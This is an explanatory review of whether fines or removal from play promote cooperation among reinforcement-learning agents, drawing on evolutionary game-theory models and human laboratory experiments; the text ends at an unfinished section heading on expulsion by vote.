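# Does learned punishment promote cooperation? Fines and removal from play in multi-agent games

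## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the kinds of sanction

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. When several agents draw on one resource, each can often increase its own reward by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. Researchers have therefore given agents ways to sanction one another. A sanction, here, is any action by which one agent makes another worse off, whatever its motive. In some games an agent can give up part of its own score to reduce another's, and in others it can remove another from play for a while.

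Whether sanctions promote cooperation involves three questions, and a good result on one does not settle the others. Agents may never learn to use the sanction. They may use it often without changing how others behave. Even where behaviour improves, the group may lose more reward through punishing than it gains from the improvement.

### The dilemma

In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores one point more by defecting whatever the other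 does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who follow their own interest get 1 each instead of 3.

Social dilemmas with more than two players take two main forms, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) define in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In a public goods dilemma, cooperating means making a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone shares, such as a lighthouse. In a commons dilemma, it means forgoing a personal benefit that would deplete something everyone shares, as when people limit their catch in a shared fishery.

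Removing a player affects a shared resource differently from a public good. Sending one fishing boat home for a week leaves more fish in the water, even if its owner has learned nothing, but sending home someone who refuses to pay for a lighthouse raises no money to build it.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game in which five players each hold one token. Tokens put into a common pool triple in value, and all five players then split the pool equally. A contributed token returns only 0.6 to the player who gave it, so that player loses 0.4 by contributing. But each player gains 2 if all five contribute, compared with nothing if none do.

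Games like these reduce cooperation to a single choice. Leibo and colleagues argue that real dilemmas unfold over time, and that "cooperative" describes a policy (an agent's whole rule for turning what it observes into actions) rather than a single move. They call a game with the same conflict of interest, played over many steps, a sequential social dilemma. An agent in such a game cannot choose restraint as a single action and has to learn the movements that amount to it. It also has to learn to punish, by finding the target, facing it and firing.

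### How a learner takes up or drops an action

Most of the simulations use independent learners. An independent learner learns from its own reward alone and treats the other agents as part of the environment, like weather that happens to shift as they learn. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

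Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, α sets the size of the correction, and γ (0.99 in their games) discounts later reward. Suppose an agent estimates the value of firing a beam at 5, and firing brings a reward of −1 and leads to a situation whose best action is also worth 5. With α at 0.1, the estimate falls from 5 to about 4.9. If nothing good follows, further firing lowers the estimate until some other action looks better. After that, the agent fires only when it picks an action at random. The share of actions picked at random falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent over training. Even at 10 per cent, with eight actions to choose from, a dropped action still comes up about a dozen times in a 1,000-step episode (one play of the game from start to reset). If circumstances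 change so that firing becomes worthwhile, the agent learns this from its random shots.

An independent learner learns to punish only if punishing tends to be followed, soon enough to affect learning, by more reward for itself, because nothing in the procedure represents the aim of changing another agent's behaviour. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for a little over a third of its full value. If the target changes its behaviour slowly and the change benefits everybody, the agent that gave up reward to punish it therefore receives only a weak learning signal. A large fine is easier for the target to learn from, because the loss comes immediately after whatever the target was doing.

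### Four kinds of sanction

Sanctions differ in what the punisher gives up, whether the punisher receives anything, and whether the target loses score or time in play.

| Sanction | Punisher pays | Punisher receives | Target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (costly punishment) | A set amount of reward | Nothing | Score |
| Removal without transfer | No fee, but time spent aiming | Nothing directly | Time in play |
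| Fine paid over to the punisher | Perhaps a fee | Some or all of the target's loss | Score |
| Subsidised punishment | A fee, or nothing | A reward or training bonus from the designer | Score or time in play |

Economists and evolutionary theorists have mostly studied fines. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which a punisher gives up γ to impose a fine β on each defector, with β > γ > 0 (this γ is not the discount above). The ratio of β to γ varies widely between studies. *Internal vs. External* (2026), a comparison of ways to write rules for groups of agents, has a game in which the punisher spends 1 token to remove 3 from the target. The beam that Hughes and colleagues give their agents takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Tang and colleagues set the two amounts equal in their experiments.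 A finding that fines work at 50 to 1 is therefore weak evidence about fines at 1 to 1.

The main example of removal without transfer is the harvesting game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Agents in this game can fire a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from play for 25 steps but doesn't directly change either agent's reward.

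A fine paid to the punisher works more like damages in a lawsuit, and may reward fining people who have done nothing wrong. The table includes it mainly for contrast, since the punisher never collects the target's loss in the games covered here. Tang and colleagues describe two earlier learning methods that do subsidise punishment, by attaching "pseudo-rewards" to the act. They call the assumption that punishing directly rewards the punisher "clearly unrealistic". Even if it were realistic, an agent that punishes because its designer rewards the act is not evidence that punishing is worth learning without that reward.

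A fine takes score from both the punisher and the target, while removal takes time in play from the target. The phrase "without transfer" does not distinguish the two sanctions, because the score a target loses to an ordinary fine isn't given to the punisher or anyone else. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gaechter, 2003) describes human punishers as people who bear a cost and get "no material gain" from it.

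Removing another agent from play has an opportunity cost. Perolat and colleagues point out that an agent is not collecting apples while it chases and aims at another. A fine delivered by a beam also takes aiming time, in addition to the fee. Unlike the fee, the opportunity cost varies with circumstances. A few steps of aiming may mean several lost apples when apples are plentiful, but hardly any when there is almost nothing left to pick.

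### Deterrence, incapacitation and who pays

A sanction can help a group by deterrence, where agents change their behaviour to avoid it, or by incapacitation, where a removed agent cannot do harm while it is away. A fine can only deter, since the fined agent is free to carry on at the next step, but removal can do either. If twelve agents share an orchard and each spends a quarter of its time knocked out, nine are picking on average, and the trees may recover even though no agent has learned to hold back. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by watching what agents do while they are in play. A deterred agent picks less or picks elsewhere, while one that was only incapacitated goes straight back to picking at full speed.

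Punishment can also matter in evolutionary models without changing its target's behavior. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes punishment that makes free riders cooperate from punishment that only lowers their payoff relative to the punisher's. The second kind can help punishers spread through a population, but by itself it adds nothing to the common pool.

Only the punisher spends points to impose a fine, but the other contributors also benefit if it works. In the earlier five-player game, when four players contribute and one does not, each contributor gains 1.4 points that round and the free rider gains 2.4. Suppose one contributor then spends 1 point to remove 3 from the free rider, who contributes in every later round. Every player now gains 2 points a round. The three contributors who did not punish are immediately 0.6 points a round better off. The punisher gains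 the same 0.6 but needs two rounds to recover the point spent. The group also needs two rounds to break even, because the punishment destroyed 4 points and the extra contribution adds 2 a round. The fine is a net loss if the game ends sooner or the free rider does not start contributing.

Everyone gains when someone punishes defectors, but punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent prefers to leave it to others. Because of this second-order free-rider problem, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, write that the sanctioning system "is itself a public good". Agents could also punish those who fail to punish, but the same problem recurs at each further level. The paper adds that when everybody contributes there is nobody to punish, so players who would punish look identical to players who never would, and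 earn the same. The non-punishers can then multiply unnoticed, leaving hardly anyone to stop defectors when they return.

The problem should be less severe for removal, because an agent that knocks out a rival may get to eat the rival's apples. Leibo and colleagues say that competition over the apples is the only possible reason to fire the beam in their two-player game. This private benefit helps explain why a selfish learner would use the sanction, but it doesn't ensure that the learner will target greedy neighbours rather than restrained ones, since the apples are equally good either way. Leibo and colleagues classify frequent use of the beam as defection.

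### Reading a Schelling diagram

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied either-or choices where only the number of people choosing each option matters, and drew the payoffs as two curves. The horizontal axis of a Schelling diagram shows how many other players choose one option, usually cooperation. One curve shows the payoff to a player who joins them, and the other shows the payoff to a player who does not.

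The rows below show the curves for the five-player game, first without fines and then under a rule that every contributor fines every free rider 0.2 at a cost of 0.1 per fine.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider, no fines | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Contributor, no fines | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Free rider, with fines | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
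| Contributor who fines | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Without fines, the free rider's curve is above the contributor's at every point on the axis, so free riding is the dominant choice. Both curves rise to the right, so each player gains when another contributes. The dominant choice is bad for the group because each player gets 2.0 if everyone contributes (the right end of the contributor's curve) but 0 if nobody does (the left end of the free rider's curve). Schelling also marks the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if nobody else does, which in this game is two players, who get 0.2 each.

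With fines, contributing earns more than free riding if three or more others contribute and fine, and less if two or fewer do. Such a group can settle with everyone contributing and fining or with everyone free riding, and the outcome may depend on how many contribute and fine at the start.

The diagram can show only two choices, though, so it omits a third, which is to contribute and leave the fining to others. A player who did this would get the payoffs in the second row, which are higher than those in the fourth row when there is a free rider to fine and equal to them when there is none. The diagram with fines therefore makes full contribution look safer than it is.

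In a simulated world, the curves cannot be calculated from a formula. Hughes and colleagues produce them by altering the game to force some agents to cooperate or free-ride, training the agents, and plotting their average returns. Perolat and colleagues plot one curve for agents that use the time-out beam and another for agents that do not, with the number of non-users along the axis. Their diagrams therefore show the incentive to use the sanction and, unlike the usual diagrams, have no curve for cooperators.

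### Four measures of a group

One agent's score is a poor guide to how a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues define four measures over an episode of T steps with N agents.

Efficiency is total reward: add up what all agents earned and divide by T. (Their text calls it an average over players, but the formula has a sum. For a fixed number of agents the difference only rescales the axis.)

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Writing Rᵢ for agent i's total reward,

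E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one of N agents earns everything. If two agents earn 30 and 10 points, equality is 0.75.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect reward. In a 1,000-step episode, agents that harvest steadily throughout score about 500, so the natural benchmark is the midpoint rather than the maximum. A group that harvests at an even rate but strips the orchard by step 200 scores about 100.

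Peace is the average number of agents in play, calculated as NT minus the total steps agents spent removed, all divided by T. Because it measures only removals, a group that never fires a beam has maximum peace even if it depletes its orchard.

These measures need care when the sanction is a fine. Peace does not measure fines, because they remove nobody from play, and Hughes and colleagues use its symbol, P, for the amount of waste that agents clear as their contribution to a public good. The equality formula assumes that total reward is positive, but large fines can make it zero or negative. Efficiency includes fines if it is calculated from agents' rewards after fines are deducted. In Hughes and colleagues' games, each hit from the fining beam lowers the group's total reward by 51 points, as much as eating 51 apples would add, so they also report how many apples the agents ate. The difference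 between apples eaten and total reward is the reward the group lost to punishment.

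## What game theory predicts for fines and for exclusion

Game theorists have studied public goods games in which contributors can fine free riders or exclude them from the benefits that contributors produce. Exclusion is this literature's closest equivalent to removing an agent from play, because an excluded player collects nothing. Most models predict that exclusion spreads more easily and lasts better than fining. Much of that advantage depends on the assumption that the remaining players can split the free rider's share among themselves.

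### One game under both sanctions

In the five-player game, contributed tokens triple in value and each contributor loses 0.4 on its own token. Fines therefore deter free riding when a free rider expects to pay more than 0.4 in total, whether one player imposes the whole amount or four players impose a little over 0.1 each.

Suppose four players contribute and one does not. The pool is worth 12, so each of the five gets 2.4. If the contributors exclude the free rider, they split the 12 four ways and get 3 each, a gain of 0.6 in that same round even if the free rider never changes its behaviour. A fine leaves the shares at 2.4, so a player who gives up some of its payoff to impose one gains nothing in return that round.

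The table shows each player's gain over its starting token when one contributor pays 0.1 to sanction the free rider. The fine is 0.5, slightly more than is needed to deter free riding. The last column is for a good that players use without dividing it.

| | No sanction | Fine | Exclusion, divided pool | Exclusion, undivided good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who sanctions | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
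| Each other contributor | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Free rider | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Group total | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

The free rider would have earned 2.0 points by contributing, so either sanction makes free riding the worse choice. Exclusion is much harsher than the fine, but with a divided pool it reduces the group's total points by less. The fine lowers the total by 0.6 (the fine plus the fee), while exclusion lowers it by only the 0.1 fee, because the other four players collect the 2.4 points that the free rider loses.

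Exclusion still has a second-order free-rider problem, though a milder one than fines. If one of the four contributors excludes the free rider, that contributor gains 0.5 and the other three gain 0.6 each. In a single round, a selfish contributor never gains by paying for a fine, even if nobody else will pay, but does gain by excluding the free rider if they expect nobody else to do it and the cost is below 0.6. This is a volunteer's dilemma, in which each player would prefer that someone else act but would rather act than have nobody do so.

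The private gain from exclusion disappears if the good isn't divided. For example, each token might make a lighthouse brighter and give every ship in range 0.6 points, however many ships there are. Four tokens still give each ship 2.4 points. Barring the free rider's ship leaves the other four with the same light as before, so the contributor who bars it loses points, just as with a fine, and the group also loses the 2.4 points the barred ship would have gained. The threat of exclusion can still deter free riding here, but no selfish player has an immediate reason to carry it out. Apples in a shared orchard are like the divided pool, because excluding one player leaves more for the others.

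### Sasaki and Uchida's comparison

Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, compare the two sanctions in an infinitely large population. Chance puts the players into groups for a single round, and players then tend to copy strategies that earn more. If z is the share of players who use a strategy, it changes at the rate

ż = z (P − P̄)

where P is that strategy's average payoff and P̄ is the average over the whole population. This is the replicator equation. The paper's illustrations use the same numbers as the worked example.

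Each version of the model has three strategies. Cooperators contribute but do not sanction, defectors contribute nothing, and the third type contributes and sanctions every defector in its group. With fines, the third type is a punisher, which loses γ for each defector and takes β from each. With exclusion, it is an excluder, which gives up some payoff for each defector it shuts out of the pool. Players recognise defectors without error and lose no payoff in doing so.

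Consider fines of 0.5 that cost the punisher 0.03 each, a far better ratio than most experiments offer. A lone punisher in a population of defectors loses 0.4 on its contribution and 0.12 on fining its four companions, while the defectors earn almost exactly 0 on average. A larger fine doesn't help, because the fine is not part of the punisher's own payoff. Punishers can displace defectors only if their share of the population starts above

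z = 1 − [(n − 1)β − σ] / [(n − 1)(β + γ)]

where n is the group size and σ is the 0.4 that a contributor loses. With these values the threshold is about 25 per cent. If β is below 0.1, the four other players cannot fine a defector more than 0.4 between them, and defectors win from any starting point.

Even if punishers get past the threshold and eliminate the defectors, they still face the second-order free-rider problem. Whenever a few defectors reappear, through mutation or immigration, punishers give up some of their payoff to fine them and cooperators do not, so each episode leaves slightly fewer punishers. Cooperation is safe only while punishers make up more than 20 per cent of the population. Sasaki and Uchida also simulated 10,000 players, all punishers at the start, with occasional mutations. Cooperators gradually replaced the punishers, and defectors then took over.

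Exclusion changes the arithmetic for the lone sanctioner. If exclusion never fails, an excluder's average payoff is

P = 2 − 4 × (cost per defector) × (share of defectors in the population)

The excluder always gets the full 2, because everyone left to share the pool has put a token in. A lone excluder among four defectors shuts out all four and collects the whole 3 that its token has become. This is profitable if exclusion costs less than 0.5 per defector, and excluders can then take over a population of defectors from any starting share. At higher costs they need a large enough starting share, as punishers always do. At a cost of 1 per defector, for instance, excluders must already be half the population.

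Excluders can also persist alongside cooperators who never exclude anyone. Within any one group, such a cooperator earns at least as much as an excluder. But cooperators sometimes land in a group with defectors and no excluder, which cannot happen to an excluder. Excluding a defector makes a difference only when no other player would have done it, and it is then worth the 0.6 of the worked example. This happens less often as excluders become common. At an exclusion cost of 0.03, the two types balance at about 63 per cent excluders and 37 per cent cooperators. These cooperators leave excluding to others, but their share stops growing well before defectors can return, which would require excluders to fall below about 4.5 per cent.

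These results depend on how reliably exclusion works. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time and the excluder bears the cost either way. Under the model's payoff rule, a lone excluder expects about 1.16 from the pool instead of 3, so the highest cost at which it can spread among defectors drops from 0.5 to about 0.04. Established excluders can withstand higher costs. With the same 50 per cent success rate, Sasaki and Uchida found that cooperation survived occasional mutations at costs of 0.13 and 0.18 but collapsed at 0.28.

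A lone excluder among four defectors also loses if it can shut out only one of them. Its tripled token is then split four ways and returns 0.75, less than the token it put in. At the low cost of 0.03, it would have to shut out at least three of the four to gain. Gaining is also harder in larger groups. With ten players and the same multiplier, the highest cost at which a lone excluder gains falls to about 0.22 per defector. A learner that has poor aim or can hit only one target at a time is therefore much worse off than the excluder in the headline result.

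### Excluders against punishers

Sasaki and Uchida never put the two sanctions in one population, but Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017) did in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, with 100 players and the same groups of five. Punishers and excluders each gave up 0.4 in payoff per defector, and the fine was also 0.4. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki also let players opt out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1, and called those who did loners.

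In a population of 100 where players almost always copy the better earner, the paper's formulas imply that in the long run excluders prevail about 59 per cent of the time, punishers 39 per cent, and cooperators, defectors and loners together 2 per cent. Defectors alone prevail less than 1 per cent of the time, so punishers keep them out nearly as well as excluders do.

The formulas imply that excluders have a larger share than punishers only because a single excluder, unlike a single punisher, can take over a population of defectors. When there are no defectors, sanctioning doesn't lower anyone's payoff, so excluders and punishers earn the same.

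Liu, Chen and Szolnoki assume that mutations are so rare that the population never contains more than two strategies at once. This assumption, which may not hold elsewhere, also helps punishers, because cooperators, punishers and defectors are never all present together. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, the presence of all three gradually reduces the number of punishers. More frequent mutation would probably widen the gap between the two sanctions.

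The two sanctions cost the same to impose but aren't equally severe. For 0.4, a punisher takes 0.4 from a defector, while an excluder can take a whole share of the pool, worth 2.4 to a lone defector among four contributors. But exclusion kept its advantage when the researchers raised the fine to more than eight times its cost, so the mild fine cannot fully explain that advantage. They found an exception when punishers also fine players who fail to punish and the fines are that severe. The excluders' payoff then turns negative and the punishers win.

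The paper also covers "pool" sanctions, where players pay a fixed fee in advance to maintain a sanctioning institution, even if there is nobody to sanction. With the fee at 0.4, plain cooperators are the most common type (38 per cent of the time), followed by pool excluders (25), defectors (19), loners (12 or 13) and pool punishers (6). Defectors do far better here than against sanctioners who pay per target, because plain cooperators don't pay the fee and so have an advantage over pool sanctioners even when there are no defectors. If pool excluders also exclude everyone who doesn't pay the fee, they take over completely.

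### Players with fixed neighbours

In all these models, any player may meet any other. *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2017) instead places players on a square grid, where each plays with and copies only near neighbours. With a multiplier of 3.8, excluders and plain cooperators together eliminated defectors as long as excluding four defectors cost less than 9.4. By Sasaki and Uchida's condition, a lone excluder in a freely mixing population gains only if that cost is below 2.8. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because the grid starts with many excluders already in place.

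Plain cooperators, the second-order free riders, help excluders survive on the grid. Without them, the highest cost that excluders can bear falls to about 6.7. An excluder beside a defector bears a heavy cost and may lose its place to the defector. A cooperator in that position bears no such cost, and if an excluder in the same group is keeping the defector away from the pool, the cooperator earns more and the defector copies it. Cooperators therefore protect the excluders behind them. This cannot happen in a freely mixing population, where players have no fixed neighbors.

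In Szolnoki and Chen's model with a multiplier of 2, fines and exclusion defeat defectors only when combined. Defectors quickly beat a mix of cooperators and punishers, and they also beat a mix of cooperators and excluders. When all three were included, the cooperators died out early, but the surviving punishers and excluders formed mixed clusters that slowly drove out the defectors.

The clusters need room to form. At one cost level in the two-strategy game, a grid of 60 by 60 players was equally likely to end with only excluders or only defectors, while grids larger than 200 by 200 always ended with only excluders. These larger grids have over 40,000 players, so the result is a poor guide to how a handful of agents will behave.

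### Repeated games and cycles

The single-round models assume that players know who the defectors are. Identifying defectors may take effort, which excluders must make even when everybody contributes. Sasaki and Uchida accept that their cooperative outcome is unstable in that case, because cooperators who skip monitoring earn more than excluders.

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) models this cost. The same five-player game now lasts ten rounds on average. Excluders pay 0.1 per game to monitor and 0.4 for each defector they expel. They expel defectors in a set round, and an expelled defector keeps what it earned before then but cannot return.

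The population cycles as in rock, paper, scissors. Excluders displace defectors, cooperators displace excluders because monitoring lowers the excluders' payoff, and defectors displace cooperators once few excluders remain. Under the paper's conditions, these numbers produce cycles if excluders expel defectors by round 8. If they wait until round 9, a lone excluder has already lost too much to the defectors to make up the loss, and everyone ends up defecting.

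Within the cycles, plain cooperators are the most common type on average, and in an infinite population earlier exclusion leads to more cooperation. A simulated population of 100 spent most of its time with many cooperators and excluders when exclusion came early, but this result depended on a fair amount of mutation and imperfect copying. When mutations are very rare and players nearly always copy the better earner, the population spends a third of its time in each of three states, including the one where everybody defects.

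A standing fee has a similar effect in single-round games. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games with switching* (2018) studies players who fine defectors when there are few of them and exclude them when there are many, and treats pure pool exclusion as a special case. For the five-player game with a total fee of 0.4, its formulas give a balance of about 76 per cent cooperators, 19 per cent defectors and 4 per cent excluders. Everyone then earns 1.6 on average, compared with 2 under full cooperation without a fee and 0 under full defection. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in the public goods game with pool exclusion* (Liu, Chen and Perc, 2019) found that a population of these three types oscillates, unless the excluders also exclude those who don't pay the fee, in which case excluders prevail.

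Cycles also occur when exclusion extends beyond a single group. In a 2022 model of "global" exclusion, summarised by the American Institute of Physics, cooperation emerges even when it is rare at first. Xiaofeng Wang, who co-created the model, attributed this to defectors, cooperators and excluders displacing one another in turn.

If someone outside the game chooses the players, no player has to give up payoff to exclude another. In *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), an organiser tends to select cooperators after the first round, and players who are not selected miss the remaining rounds. This promotes cooperation. Players can't leave the burden of excluding defectors to others, because no player bears it, but the model also doesn't explain why players would exclude one another.

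### Newer models of fines

Fines look more useful when players can also withhold help. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) combines fines with reciprocity, in which players help according to how others have behaved. In this model, punishment raises the group's welfare by sustaining more cooperation. Some defectors remain permanently, and they protect the cooperators by competing with other kinds of free rider that would otherwise invade. The combined strategy also survives when its complexity slightly lowers the payoff of players who use it, a reduction that undermines simpler forms of reciprocity. Because the benefit comes from combining fines with reciprocity, it isn't evidence that fines would raise welfare among players who cannot reciprocate.

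The option to stay out of the game also matters. In Liu, Chen and Szolnoki's model, loners take a fixed payoff and have no effect on the public good. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop that simplification and conclude that non-participants' effects change how costly punishment evolves.

### When the sanction hits the wrong player

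Most of these models define a punisher or excluder as someone who targets free riders, but the payoffs alone don't require this. In the worked example, suppose the excluder shuts out a contributor that has already put in its token, and the free rider stays. The remaining four players again split 12 points and get 3 each, so the excluder gains the same 0.6 as it would from excluding the free rider. In a repeated game, it would lose the victim's willingness to contribute in the next round, but this doesn't matter in a single-round game.

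Free riders can also collect this gain. *Nonlinear Dynamics of Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2026) adds "inconsistent moralists", who contribute nothing and pay to exclude other free riders. In a group of three contributors, one ordinary free rider and one moralist, excluding the free rider raises the moralist's share from 1.8 to 2.25. Moralists still die out, because among themselves they pay to exclude one another from an empty pool, and because excluders who contribute always earn more.

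The paper argues that moralists nonetheless help cooperation along, by making life harder for ordinary free riders until contributing excluders take over. Its own stability analysis limits that claim. Moralists cannot invade a population of ordinary free riders, and contributing excluders can do so only if

r > 1 + (N − 1) × (cost per exclusion)

where r is the multiplier and N is the group size. For the five-player game this again means a cost below 0.5, exactly as in Sasaki and Uchida's model, which has no moralists. Their help can matter only in populations that already contain them.

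Other models let players exclude cooperators deliberately. Liu, Chen and Perc found that adding antisocial excluders produces a cycle in which cooperators survive alongside the other types, and that excluders of free riders still win if they also exclude those who don't pay for exclusion. *Antisocial peer exclusion does not eliminate the effectiveness of prosocial peer exclusion* (2024) reports the result in its title for a spatial game. Sasaki and Uchida tested excluders who also shut out plain cooperators when defectors are present. In preliminary simulations, ordinary excluders and cooperators usually displaced them.

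Fines seem more open than exclusion to misuse against cooperators. Sasaki and Uchida cite earlier work in which evolution favoured fines aimed at cooperators. But the evidence that exclusion is robust comes from models in which excluding defectors was a ready-made strategy that players could copy from the start.

### Copying a strategy and learning one

Throughout this literature, the modeller writes a short list of complete strategies, and each strategy spreads when players copy those who earn more. One such strategy is "contribute, identify the free riders and exclude all of them". Players adopt it as a whole, so they don't have to discover that free riders are the right targets, or that excluding people increases earnings only if somebody is contributing.

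An agent that learns by trial and error has to learn these parts separately. It may learn to exclude before it learns to contribute, which would make it an inconsistent moralist. It may also learn to exclude whoever is nearest. The same problem arises in simulations where Q-learning agents fine one another, and people who vote on expulsions in the laboratory must also decide for themselves whom to expel.

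Copying also makes the consequences of a sanction easier to detect. In the replicator equation, a strategy grows according to its average payoff over every group it might meet, so even a small advantage eventually makes it more common. A single learner sees only its own noisy rewards, and the immediate gain of 0.6 from exclusion should be much easier to detect in them than the delayed benefit of a fine.

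Exclusion in the models is simpler than removal in a simulated world. It shuts a player out of the pool for the round, or for the rest of the game in Liu, Xiao and colleagues' version. Liu and colleagues leave the case where excluded players return after a while to future work. A time-out beam creates that case, and the agent that fired it may have to aim again once its target returns.

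## What people do in laboratory games with fines and expulsion

Since the early 1990s, economists have tested whether people will pay to fine somebody they will never meet again, using volunteers who keep the money they make. In most of these experiments they do, although a player who cared only about their own earnings would not. Volunteers also vote to expel free riders, even when the vote costs money. Fines usually raise contributions, but groups that use them often end up no richer. Groups did end up richer in the two main experiments on expulsion.

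### Fines in games played in rounds

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave groups of eight a resource they could overuse, like a shared fishing ground. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine one another, and some had one conversation followed by repeated chances to fine. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) summarise the results in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*. Participants who could neither talk nor fine overharvested heavily. Fines raised the gross harvest, but the fees and fines cost more than the groups gained. Groups made a net gain when they could talk and decide whether to have fines and how large to make the fees and fines.

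Ostrom and colleagues kept the same people together for many rounds, so even a selfish participant could recover the fee for fining someone if that person behaved better later. Fehr and Gaechter removed this selfish reason to fine in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*. Their participants played a public goods game in groups of four, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two people met twice. A participant could give up 1 unit of money to take 3 from another group member. Contributions rose over six rounds with fines and fell over six rounds without them.

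In an earlier experiment, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gaechter, 2000), the same two researchers compared reshuffled groups with fixed ones over ten rounds with fines and ten without. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) note that fines in such games push contributions almost to the maximum but do not significantly raise earnings once the cost of punishing is counted.

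That is unsurprising given the game's payoffs. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to each of the four members, a net gain to the group of 0.6. A fine that costs the punisher 1 unit and takes 3 from the target destroys 4 units, so contributions must rise by nearly 7 units for the group to break even. If a player who gave nothing is fined and then gives 7 of their 20 units in the next round, the group roughly recovers the loss from one fine.

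### Misdirected fines and net losses

People also fine high contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gaechter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a fining game with 16 groups of participants from different parts of the world. In some places people fined only low contributors, but in others they fined high contributors just as much, and in some of these places fines did not raise cooperation at all. Fining of high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The rules of the game were the same everywhere, so the difference came from what participants brought to it.

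Dreber and colleagues (2008), in *Winners Don't Punish*, studied pairs of players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option of paying 1 to take 4 from the other player. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned the most tended not to use it. This correlation makes it hard to argue that individuals punish because it raises their earnings. It doesn't show that punishing lowered their earnings, because someone paired with a stubborn defector will earn little and will also have more occasion to punish.

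The main reply is that these games end too soon. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gaechter, Renner and Sefton (2008) had fixed groups of three play for either 10 or 50 rounds. In the 50-round games, groups that could fine earned more than groups that could not. Most of the cost of punishment comes early, while people are learning that others will punish. Later the threat is often enough to keep contributions up, so the group pays for few fines. The reply seems right, though it depends on fines changing behaviour.

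### Fines in a foraging game

Janssen and colleagues tested fines in a setting much closer to the simulated worlds where artificial agents learn. Five people steered figures around a grid of 29 by 29 cells and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left. A group that grabbed everything at once got only a few more than the initial 210 tokens in a four-minute period, while a group that held back could collect about 665. At any moment a player could pay 1 token to fine another player 2.

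Each of the 33 groups played six periods. In three of them the players could chat in writing beforehand, fine one another, or do both, and in the other three they could do neither. About half the groups started with the periods that allowed neither, and these groups stripped the grid in about 90 seconds.

The ability to chat raised a group's gross harvest by about 92 tokens per period, from a baseline of roughly 300. The ability to fine raised it by about 4 tokens, with a standard error of 22, so it had no detectable effect. When players gained the ability to fine after three periods without it, their groups' earnings fell significantly.

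Players who could not chat imposed about three fines per period, which destroyed about nine tokens, a small direct cost. These fines failed mainly because players who had been fined went on harvesting like everyone else. When players could chat, those who were fined slowed their harvesting.

Janssen and colleagues argue that players in a game like this cannot clearly tell what an unexplained fine is for. A player who loses two tokens might have taken too much, harvested in the wrong place or moved too fast. In a public goods game with one decision per round, the fine can only be about that decision. The small size of the fine may also have mattered, since two tokens were only about 3 per cent of what a player typically collected in a period. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same fine was followed by slower harvesting when players could chat.

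Players who had been fined retaliated 13 per cent of the time when they could not chat and 9 per cent when they could. In a survey afterwards, people who could not chat said fear of retaliation was an important reason they did not fine others. In half of the periods where fines were possible, nobody fined anyone.

Fines also seem to have weakened agreements that players had reached by talking. Groups that had only chat in the first three periods still earned most of what they had before once the chat ended. Groups that had both chat and fines did worse after losing them, and the drop came from the groups that had used fines. This may be partly a selection effect, since a group with a weak agreement has more reason to fine people and is also more likely to stop cooperating later.

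### Expulsion by vote

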